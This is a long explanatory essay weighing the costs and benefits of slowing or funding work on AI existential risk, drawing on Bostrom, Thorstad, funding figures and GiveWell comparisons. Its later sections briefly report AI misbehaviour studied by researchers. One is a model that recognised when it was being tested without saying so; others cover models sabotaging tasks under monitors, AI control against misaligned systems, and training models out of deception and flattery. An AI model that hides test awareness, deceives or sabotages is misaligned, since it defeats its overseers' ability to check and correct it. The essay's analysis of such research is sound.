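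But the 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. Even if people have 40 years left on average, fewer than one in 40 may die next year, because most of the deaths come later. Using 0.75 percent in the formula lengthens the delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about eleven years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but still far longer than the delay in the table.

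In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course tends to be moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. Researchers could learn much more from testing the real system than from testing its weaker predecessors, and they would learn most of it early in the pause. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers, or by letting better chips pile up so that progress leaps ahead when the pause ends. People would also disagree about how long to wait, because the old and the seriously ill might not survive a delay that would make very little difference to a healthy 20-year-old.

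### Spending on safety without a long delay

Concern for people alive now can favour heavy spending on safety and still count against a long delay. Suppose a new AI system would end ageing if it worked, but has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If society launches it today, each person has an 80 percent chance of surviving.

Extra safety research that lowers the risk to 15 percent without delaying the launch raises the chance of surviving to 85 percent. If the same improvement takes two years, about 1.5 percent of people die in the meantime, and the chance of surviving is just under 84 percent, which is still better than launching today. But if society waits 30 years to remove the risk completely, people alive now gain nothing on average, because at least a fifth of them will have died of other causes by then.

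In this example, almost all the harm from delay depends on the assumption that AI would soon make people live much longer. If new treatments took decades to reach patients, or never arrived, people alive now would lose much less by waiting, while extinction would still kill all of them.

The conclusion also depends on counting only people who are already alive. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, though he thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one.

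## Do future generations and small probabilities strengthen the case?

The calculations for people alive now leave out everyone who would live later if humanity survived. There could be so many of these people that, if counted, they would outweigh everything else.

### The size of the future

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater loss in going from peace to the first war than from the first war to the second. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because killing everyone would end a human history that might otherwise continue for a billion years.

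In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) calculates that 10^16 people (ten million billion) could still live if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement. If minds running on computers count too, he thinks the future could hold at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

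Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applies the same reasoning to the speed of progress. If people could eventually settle the surrounding supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Extinction would still be far worse, because it would lose the whole future, while a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His 2026 calculation for people alive now gave delays of months or years.

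Bostrom's argument assumes that additional lives are good, that their value adds up, and that it doesn't matter when people live or whether they exist yet. It also assumes that humanity has a good chance of a very long future if it survives the present danger.

### Why a high risk is not enough

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, challenges that last assumption without disputing Bostrom's ethics. He starts from a simple model by Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, q. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − q)/q, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

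Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × q. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − q)/q for the later ones, which adds up to v/q. So:

gain = (f × q) × (v/q) = f × v

Removing a tenth of the risk gains a tenth of a century, whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20 percent, the chance of survival rises by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 2 percent, the chance rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth fifty centuries.

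A tenth of a century of human life is very valuable, but no longer valuable enough to outweigh everything else. Thorstad gives the example of an action that lowers this century's risk by one trillionth. In the simple model, that action is worth at most a trillionth of a century of human life. Lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Assuming that later centuries will be better or more populous does not strengthen the case much either. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth gains 4.5 times the value of the present century, while cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth gains 49,950 times that value. Growth therefore makes the far future matter most to people who think the risk is low, and they do not usually call for urgent action.

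The result changes if the present is a time of perils, meaning that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. If the risk falls to p after this century, survival is worth v/p, and the gain becomes:

gain = (f × q) × (v/p) = f × v × q/p

If f is 0.1, q is 0.2 and p is 0.001, the gain is twenty centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stayed at 20 percent.

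The danger also has to end soon. This table shows the gain, in centuries, from cutting a 20 percent risk this century by a tenth. The one-century column follows from the formula above, and the other columns are Thorstad's.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
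| 0.1 percent | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity has only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of getting through it, so surviving the first century achieves little.

*High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect a short time of perils. People might become wiser, for example by cooperating across borders. But several countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting any one of them with the rest of the world would multiply the number of people it protects by at most twenty. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by far more than that could achieve. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues, but his model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the largest risks seem to come from new technology. Settling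 other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000 and total existential risk at one in six. A hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth could probably also reach Mars.

Thorstad leaves out a fourth possibility, that AI itself ends the danger, because he thinks it raises too many questions to settle in one paper.

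### Could an intelligence explosion end the danger?

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit estimate for governments, expects existential risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. *Time of perils*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, lists his reasons. Cheap sensors and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and local production could let an economy regrow after a disaster. Well-aligned AI systems could block attacks by misaligned ones. AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

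An intelligence explosion could bring these protections within decades. AI systems can be copied and don't die of old age, so a system with good goals might keep those goals much longer than any human institution could. In Thorstad's model, this would shorten the dangerous period and lower p. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then be especially valuable, because humanity would also get the technology that protects it from other dangers.

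Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives reasons to expect the opposite. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not the system escapes control. Faster science might uncover what he calls "recipes for ruin", such as cheap ways to make a devastating pathogen. An AI system that did whatever its user asked would help people find and follow them. Nielsen adds that alignment research makes powerful systems easier to sell, which speeds up their development. If he is right, solving the alignment problem could leave people in more danger than before.

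Thorstad also argues that people who think existential risk is high today usually blame powerful new technologies, but later technologies will be even more powerful. An intelligence explosion would bring more of them sooner, so one century might contain dangers that would otherwise be spread over several.

Shulman and Nielsen could both be right about what AI makes possible. The outcome would depend on whether someone could stop every dangerous use of AI. If many rival groups had their own superintelligent systems, one reckless group might cause a catastrophe. A single authority with overwhelming power could prevent that, but it might also become a permanent tyranny. The safest world for Shulman's purposes would need an authority that is almost impossible to overthrow and never abuses its power, and nobody knows how to build one.

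### A small chance of a very long future

Even a small chance that we live in a time of perils can make the far future dominate the calculation. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent in every century, and a 1 percent chance that it falls to one in a million after this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, adds an expected tenth of a century in the first case and 20,000 centuries in the second. Weighted by their probabilities, the average gain is about 200 centuries.

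Ruling out the second case completely would be hard to justify. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, considers a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the rate assumed in the Stern Review of climate economics. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years. Someone who is certain that the risk will never fall must be almost as certain that humanity won't last that long.

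So Thorstad is right that a high risk doesn't by itself make preventing extinction astronomically valuable, but even a small chance of a time of perils can make the expected value astronomical. In this example, though, almost all of that value comes from a 1 percent chance. The same reasoning would work with a one-in-a-billion chance of a long enough future, and many people find that hard to accept.

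### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom himself illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous reward. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But however low he puts the chance that the promise is true, the stranger can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

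One response is that people may treat a sufficiently small probability as if it were zero, as Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). The difficulty is choosing the threshold. If someone ignores chances below one in a million, a tiny change in the evidence can make an overwhelmingly important outcome irrelevant.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by contrast, defends the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is better than the certainty of something modest, which philosophers call "fanaticism". One argument for it starts with a trade that seems reasonable, accepting a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly better prize. Anyone who accepts every such trade eventually gives up a certain, modest good for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

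In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard this is to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9 percent chance of working, and then keeps offering ten times as many years for another small cut in the probability. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

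Someone who doesn't want to accept the last ticket has two options. They can refuse one of the trades, even though it offers an enormous gain for a tiny extra risk. Or they can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Both options seem wrong to most people, and so does accepting the last ticket.

Following Monton's rule means refusing one of the trades. That may be the least bad choice, but philosophers haven't agreed on it, so a government or donor would be unwise to base a budget solely on a figure like 10^52 lives.

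### Small risks and small contributions

This dispute doesn't make AI risk itself a Pascal's mugging. People routinely take precautions against accidents much less likely than even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. If that figure is anywhere near right, a government following a sensible rule for ignoring tiny probabilities would not ignore AI risk.

The chance that one person's contribution makes the difference is far smaller. Suppose a $10 billion programme would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and every dollar helps equally. A donor who gives $10,000 then has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. If a million such donors each decided not to give because that chance is so small, together they would give up a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction.

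It therefore makes more sense to apply a rule like Monton's to the whole programme than to each donation. Similarly, a single vote in a large election is very unlikely to decide the result, even though the votes together always do. Each donor controls only their own money, but, to use invented numbers, a donation with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people would still save eight lives in expectation, even if future generations count for nothing.

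The far-future argument comes closer to the mugging when it justifies a project that would barely lower the risk. If the whole $10 billion programme, and not just one donor's share, had a one-in-a-billion chance of working, its expected benefit to people alive now would be eight lives, and only an immense future population could make it look worthwhile.

### Does it matter if future people never exist?

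Bostrom's argument treats a happy life that never begins as a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected that idea in 1973, writing that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On Narveson's view, extinction is terrible for those who die in it, but the people who would have come later lose nothing, because they never exist.

Bostrom accepts in *Astronomical Waste* that this would greatly weaken his conclusion. In 2003, sudden extinction would have deprived six billion people of perhaps 40 years of life each on average, a loss he put in the same range as those from world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be a very important goal but would no longer outweigh all others. He adds that if some people alive now could live long enough to enjoy the benefits of settling space, they would have much more to lose from extinction, but also more to lose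 from slow progress.

Suppose a couple could have a child now who would have a good life, or wait a few months and have a different child who would have a much better one. Waiting seems better, but neutrality makes this hard to explain, because it implies that adding either child makes the world neither better nor worse.

The view that total welfare is what matters also has a problem, because it implies that a very happy population would be worse than a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

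Someone unsure which view is right might give future lives a little weight, but even at a thousandth of the weight of a life today, Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would together outweigh everyone now alive by more than a thousand to one. The view with the largest numbers can then determine the conclusion even if it is probably false. This is close to the reasoning that leads Pascal to hand over his wallet in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

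Human extinction caused by AI might not leave the world empty. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, not as one biological species, so much of the value he wants to protect might survive if AI systems replaced people and had good lives of their own. If the AI systems had no experiences, that value would be lost, and if they suffered, the outcome could be worse than an empty universe.

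### How far ahead can anyone see?

The effects of most actions soon become impossible to trace. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a strong tendency for them to "wash out", often within years and especially over centuries. A law, for example, lasts only until a later government repeals it.

Extinction is the clearest example of a lasting change, since an extinct species doesn't come back. William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that AI could make other changes last too. His summary of the paper for Forethought, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, gives AI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power as examples, though he isn't very confident that such changes will happen. If they do, preventing extinction isn't the only way to affect the far future. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill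 and Assadi (2026) therefore reject Bostrom's rule that altruists should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. They think the rule treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, even though people could also influence which values and institutions last.

It is harder to know which actions would make extinction less likely. Bostrom himself writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more for its side effects on existential risk than for the lives saved, and that those effects could be good or bad. If nobody can tell whether saving a billion people would raise or lower the risk, it may also be hard to be confident that a research grant would lower it.

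In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Greaves explains when this kind of ignorance matters. Helping a stranger across the road might change who gets born centuries from now, but we have no more reason to expect that to make things worse than better, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. They don't cancel so easily when we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no good way to weigh them. Alignment research fits this description, since it might prevent a takeover or might bring forward the dangerous technologies that worry Nielsen.

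Suppose a donor thinks a project has a 51 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point and a 49 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the project saves two million lives in expectation. If the probabilities were reversed, it would lose two million in expectation. Counting future generations raises the stakes in both cases but doesn't help the donor tell which case they are in.

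## What does money spent on AI risk achieve, compared with other uses?

A donor who can't trace a grant's distant effects can still compare what it buys with what the same money would buy elsewhere. This comparison has changed quickly because the money available for reducing AI risk has grown several-fold in two years.

### Who pays, and for how many people

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main philanthropic funders. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

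| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What to know about the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Covers catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | An estimate, with no list of grants published by 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | An aim from a page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes other causes, such as animal welfare |
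| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | Money it plans to raise |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | One round of grants |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Partly estimates |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, which covers technical safety research, security and helping people enter the field. By the same measure, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

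The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers AI's effects on young people and defence against biological and cyber attacks, so only part of the $250 million would go to keeping AI systems under control.

Governments spend less. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems, has a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, according to the science ministry, DSIT. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for the institute but did not state the period it covers. The American equivalent gets $10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

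Spending inside the AI companies is harder to establish. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a rough estimate, and any such count depends on how one classifies engineers who work on both safety and products.

In 2025, roughly 600 people worked full time on technical research at safety organisations and in company safety teams. Another 500 or so worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical projects. In 2022, the total was about 400. These counts miss many university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

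AI development gets far more money than work on AI risk. Chan and colleagues note that the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If that share were only half a percent, or about $150 billion a year, it would be 80 times the philanthropic total for 2026.

AI safety is still a small field compared with the AI industry, but it is no longer small in absolute terms. Safety papers made up 8.3 percent of those accepted at leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, up from 0.3 percent in 2019, and most came from researchers with no known link to a safety organisation or funder. The best-known projects now have funding, so an extra dollar probably achieves less than it did when Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021.

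### Money, people or access?

Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its work. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a manager there writes that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money usually goes unspent for another year.

A commenter on the post found this hard to believe, because he could name five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use. The manager replied that some organisations want other funders so that they don't depend on one, that some of the extra work would fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and that its staff have no time to investigate the rest. So a new grantmaker contributes less than the $30 million figure suggests. If the money would otherwise be granted a year later, the grantmaker has brought it forward by a year, which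 is valuable but less so than adding $30 million.

Smaller projects do seem to be short of money. Manifund reports on a 2026 round of small grants in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects. A donor with $10,000 may therefore find good projects that a billion-dollar fund has no time to look for.

Experienced people are scarcer than beginners. Training programmes in AI safety expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. But there are too few senior researchers to supervise the graduates, and organisations struggle to find managers who know the field. Money helps only slowly with this, because experience takes years to gain.

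Researchers also need to see what happens inside AI companies, and companies can refuse them access however much money a funder offers. Even the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had only six days at OpenAI.

### What the money buys

The largest grants go to technical safety research. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. Another grant of more than $70 million over two years will let Redwood Research expand. Redwood is known for its work on AI control, the effort to prevent a system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned.

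The best evidence that such research is useful comes from experiments on existing systems. In one, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often recognised when it was being tested without saying so. Such results show that research can expose a hidden problem, but not that a company will fix it or that the fix will work on a more capable system. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, so the growth in funding has not yet been enough to reverse that trend.

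Evaluation measures what AI systems can do and how they behave. Epoch AI, which compiles the capabilities index, is getting $68 million from Coefficient Giving over three years. Outside evaluators have found things that companies missed or left out. For example, METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration. But a measurement lowers the risk only if it leads someone to act, for instance by delaying a release.

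Policy work can be cheap for what it might achieve, because one law binds every company. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, gives the example of the European Union's AI Office, which has the power to enforce safety standards but not the capacity. Non-profits are helping, and Founders Pledge lists the cost of one such team, at the research group FAR.AI, as $500,000. But it is very hard to tell how much any one team contributes, because many groups try to influence the same law and nobody knows what officials would have done without them.

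### Why visibility comes first

Chan and colleagues recommend three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. They argue that governments have to prepare before an explosion starts, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. But much of the information governments need to decide when to use those preparations exists only inside the companies.

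They therefore suggest that companies report a standard set of facts to governments and outside auditors.

| Question | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Could an intelligence explosion happen? | How they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers |
| Has one begun? | The share of research contributions that AI systems make, and how fast algorithms improve |
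| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to use a new system internally, who oversees it, and what has gone wrong |

The figures on spending would give economists better estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could require outside experts to evaluate systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at power plants.

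Governments could constrain an explosion in AI capabilities by making further development depend on adequate safety measures, or by limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs, and pay for ways to check that rival countries are keeping an agreement. Preparing society would include making emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, and improving medical defences against engineered diseases.

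Visibility is the easiest of the three to justify under uncertainty, since the information is useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming. It may also be fairly cheap. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between rival AI companies. But these inspections depend on the companies' consent, and mandatory ones need a law.

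### Can safety spending speed up AI?

Safety researchers helped develop the method of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. The method made models better at following instructions and helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of money into AI development. A donor who funded that research to make AI safer may therefore also have sped up its development. Grants to AI companies can do this more directly. A commenter on the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

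It is hard to tell how much difference this made, because companies had strong commercial reasons to find the same method themselves. If the safety researchers brought it forward by only a few months, they did little harm but also deserve little credit for the better behaviour.

Nielsen's point that alignment research makes AI easier to sell applies to training models to be obedient, but not to inspecting data centres. Published research is more often about obedience. Between 2019 and 2026, the leading machine-learning conferences accepted 457 papers on training models to behave as intended and only nine on control, although much safety research appears elsewhere.

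### How much must the risk fall to match a good charity?

The charity evaluator GiveWell looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its four top charities saved lives at an average cost of $3,500 to $5,500 per life in 2022–2024. Vitamin A supplements were the cheapest and malaria nets the most expensive.

At $5,000 a life, $4 billion would save 800,000 people, or one in every 10,000 people alive. The same amount spent on AI risk would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. How hard that is depends partly on how high the risk is to begin with.

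| Chance of extinction without the spending | Share of the risk that $4 billion has to remove |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.4 percent (close to the superforecasters' median) | 2.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent |

This test is much stricter than the one Shulman and Thornley applied to the US government. On their valuation of American lives, $10 billion was worth spending if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To match GiveWell's charities, the same $10 billion has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 4,000. A programme could therefore be a good use of American taxes and still do less good than spending the same money on malaria nets. The spending that Jones's estimates support could also do less good than malaria nets, since he too valued lives at millions of dollars each.

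Several adjustments could move the threshold.

- **The price of saving a life.** GiveWell could not spend an extra $4 billion at $5,000 a life straight away, since it made only $418 million in grants in 2025 and the cheapest opportunities would run out. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) estimates that more than $1 billion in earlier funding had saved over 100,000 lives, which is closer to $10,000 each. At that price, the required reduction halves to 0.005 percentage points.
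- **Years of life.** The charities mostly save young children. If each child gains 60 years and the average person alive has 40 left, counting years instead of lives raises the threshold by half, to 0.015 points.
- **The chance of doing harm.** Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the AI spending backfires and raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise have lowered it. The expected benefit is then only half as large, so the reduction when things go well has to be 0.02 points.

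The comparison also leaves out future generations and any loss of control that people would survive. Including either would favour spending on AI.

### Why nobody can measure the reduction

Researchers know that malaria nets work because they have compared places that received nets with similar places that didn't. They would need millions of worlds in each group to detect a fall in the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.99 percent in the same way. Because there is only one world, they won't know whether spending on AI risk prevented its extinction, even if it survives.

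Researchers can measure intermediate steps, such as how often a monitoring system catches a model that tries to sabotage its task. To convert those measurements into a change in extinction risk, they must also estimate how likely it is that companies would use the monitor, that it would catch a more capable system, and that this system would otherwise have caused a catastrophe. If each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the combined result could be 27 times too high or too low. A grant that seems five times as cost-effective as malaria nets could then be only about a fifth as cost-effective.

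Coefficient Giving concedes that moving money isn't its goal, but treats the sums it commits as a sign that it is finding good opportunities. These sums are weak evidence, because a funder that has decided to spend more will approve more grants even if the quality of proposals stays the same. Anyone who recommends spending $4 billion on AI rather than malaria nets, for the sake of people alive now, should be able to describe a plausible way for that money to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000.

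### What the money and people would otherwise do

Other causes urgently need money. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from preventable causes. Cuts in foreign aid have opened new gaps in malaria prevention and HIV treatment. At $5,000 per life saved, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI in 2026 could save 200,000 people if spent on global health instead.

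AI spending has so far grown without a cut to the health budget. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's grants from $175 million to $1 billion, though *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) notes that this may be a one-off. GiveWell has lowered its bar for funding programmes from eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark to six times, so the last dollar given to global health buys somewhat less than before. Spending that dollar on AI instead therefore gives up less health benefit than it used to, but it does still give up some, because GiveWell says its needs far exceed the funds it expects to raise.

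Taking a job in AI safety can also mean giving less to other causes. Someone who could give $50,000 a year to GiveWell's charities from a well-paid job would save about ten lives a year. If they take a lower-paid post in AI safety and can no longer give, their work has to do more good than saving those ten lives. The good they add depends on how much better they are at the job than the person who would otherwise have been hired. That difference may be large for a rare senior researcher and close to zero for a graduate who narrowly beats a hundred similar applicants.

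### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more anyway.

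This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that people have a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about governments and donors, because their budgets are fixed and their time is limited. In its October 2026 package, HM Treasury promised £120 million to the AI Security Institute and £23 million over three years to an institute that studies AI's effects on jobs and living standards. Britain can fund both, but money spent on one institute isn't available for the other.

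Some spending reduces both present harms and the risks from future AI. Auditors who can see how a company uses its AI systems may find discrimination as well as sabotage, and better cyber defences also help against today's criminals. Research on systems that don't exist yet competes more directly with work on present harms.

### Why a large funder might spread its money

The cause that wins the break-even comparison shouldn't necessarily get all the money, because each extra dollar may achieve less than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first $100 million spent on AI risk lowers the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, and each further $100 million achieves half as much as the last. A funder might then stop once the next $100 million would do more good elsewhere.

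| Spending | Lives saved in expectation on AI risk | Lives saved by health charities at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Second | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Third | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 20,000 |

In this example, a funder with a billion dollars would do best to spend about $300 million on AI risk and the rest on health. A $10,000 gift hardly changes what the next dollar achieves, so a donor giving that much would do best to give it all to one cause. That cause is AI risk if other people have already given $100 million to AI risk, and health if they have given $400 million to AI risk.

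Nobody knows the real numbers, which gives a large funder another reason to support several kinds of work. A funder that pays only for alignment research gets little if the main danger turns out to be a coup carried out with obedient AI systems. If it also pays for audits, biological defences and malaria nets, it can learn which grants produce results and move money towards them, although results on extinction risk will always be indirect.

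## If AI will speed up safety research too, when should the money be spent?

A large funder also has to decide when to spend. If AI systems are about to take over most AI research, they could take over most safety research too, and the human work that donors pay for today might be a tiny part of the total. But if the acceleration is very fast, there may be no time to spend money once it begins.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* says AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once their systems can improve themselves. If so, today's spending is valuable mainly for how much it helps that later work succeed.

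### Two years of human work in five weeks

Suppose 1,000 people work on safety for two years, supplying 2,000 researcher-years. At the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate, one company could run the equivalent of 2 million researchers after full automation. If it assigned 1 percent of them, or 20,000, to safety, they would supply as many researcher-years in about five weeks.

By the same arithmetic, raising the share from 1 to 2 percent for one month would add as much labour as 1,000 people supply in 20 months. But safety research could still fall behind, because the company could devote up to 99 times as much labour to making its systems more capable.

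The comparison also assumes that an automated researcher is as good as a person. AI systems may run experiments well but choose the wrong ones, and people may be unable to tell whether the results are right. Limited computing power and steps that have to be done in order would slow safety research too.

### Why some work is worth more early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) starts with a reason to wait. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may later learn that a different danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

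Other work is worth more when it is done early. The sooner someone corrects a field heading in the wrong direction, the less effort it wastes. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come early. An hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of work later. Research that has to happen in stages also needs to start early, though Ord was unsure how many years ahead.

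Ord was planning for 25 to 35 years, because experts in a survey he cites gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. If that is right, recruiting beginners is less valuable than Ord thought, since many would still be learning when automation arrived. His reason for waiting is also weaker, because researchers can now study systems that resemble the ones they worry about. Setting the right direction and starting slow work early are still as important as before.

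### How well AI does safety research so far

According to *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic researchers have more promising ideas for safety research than people to test them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could do some of this work. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and letting users trick the model into helping with something harmful.

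For each fault, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small AI model. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again. The score was how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods scored between 26 and 96 percent, depending on the fault. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

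Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, but the conditions differed. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

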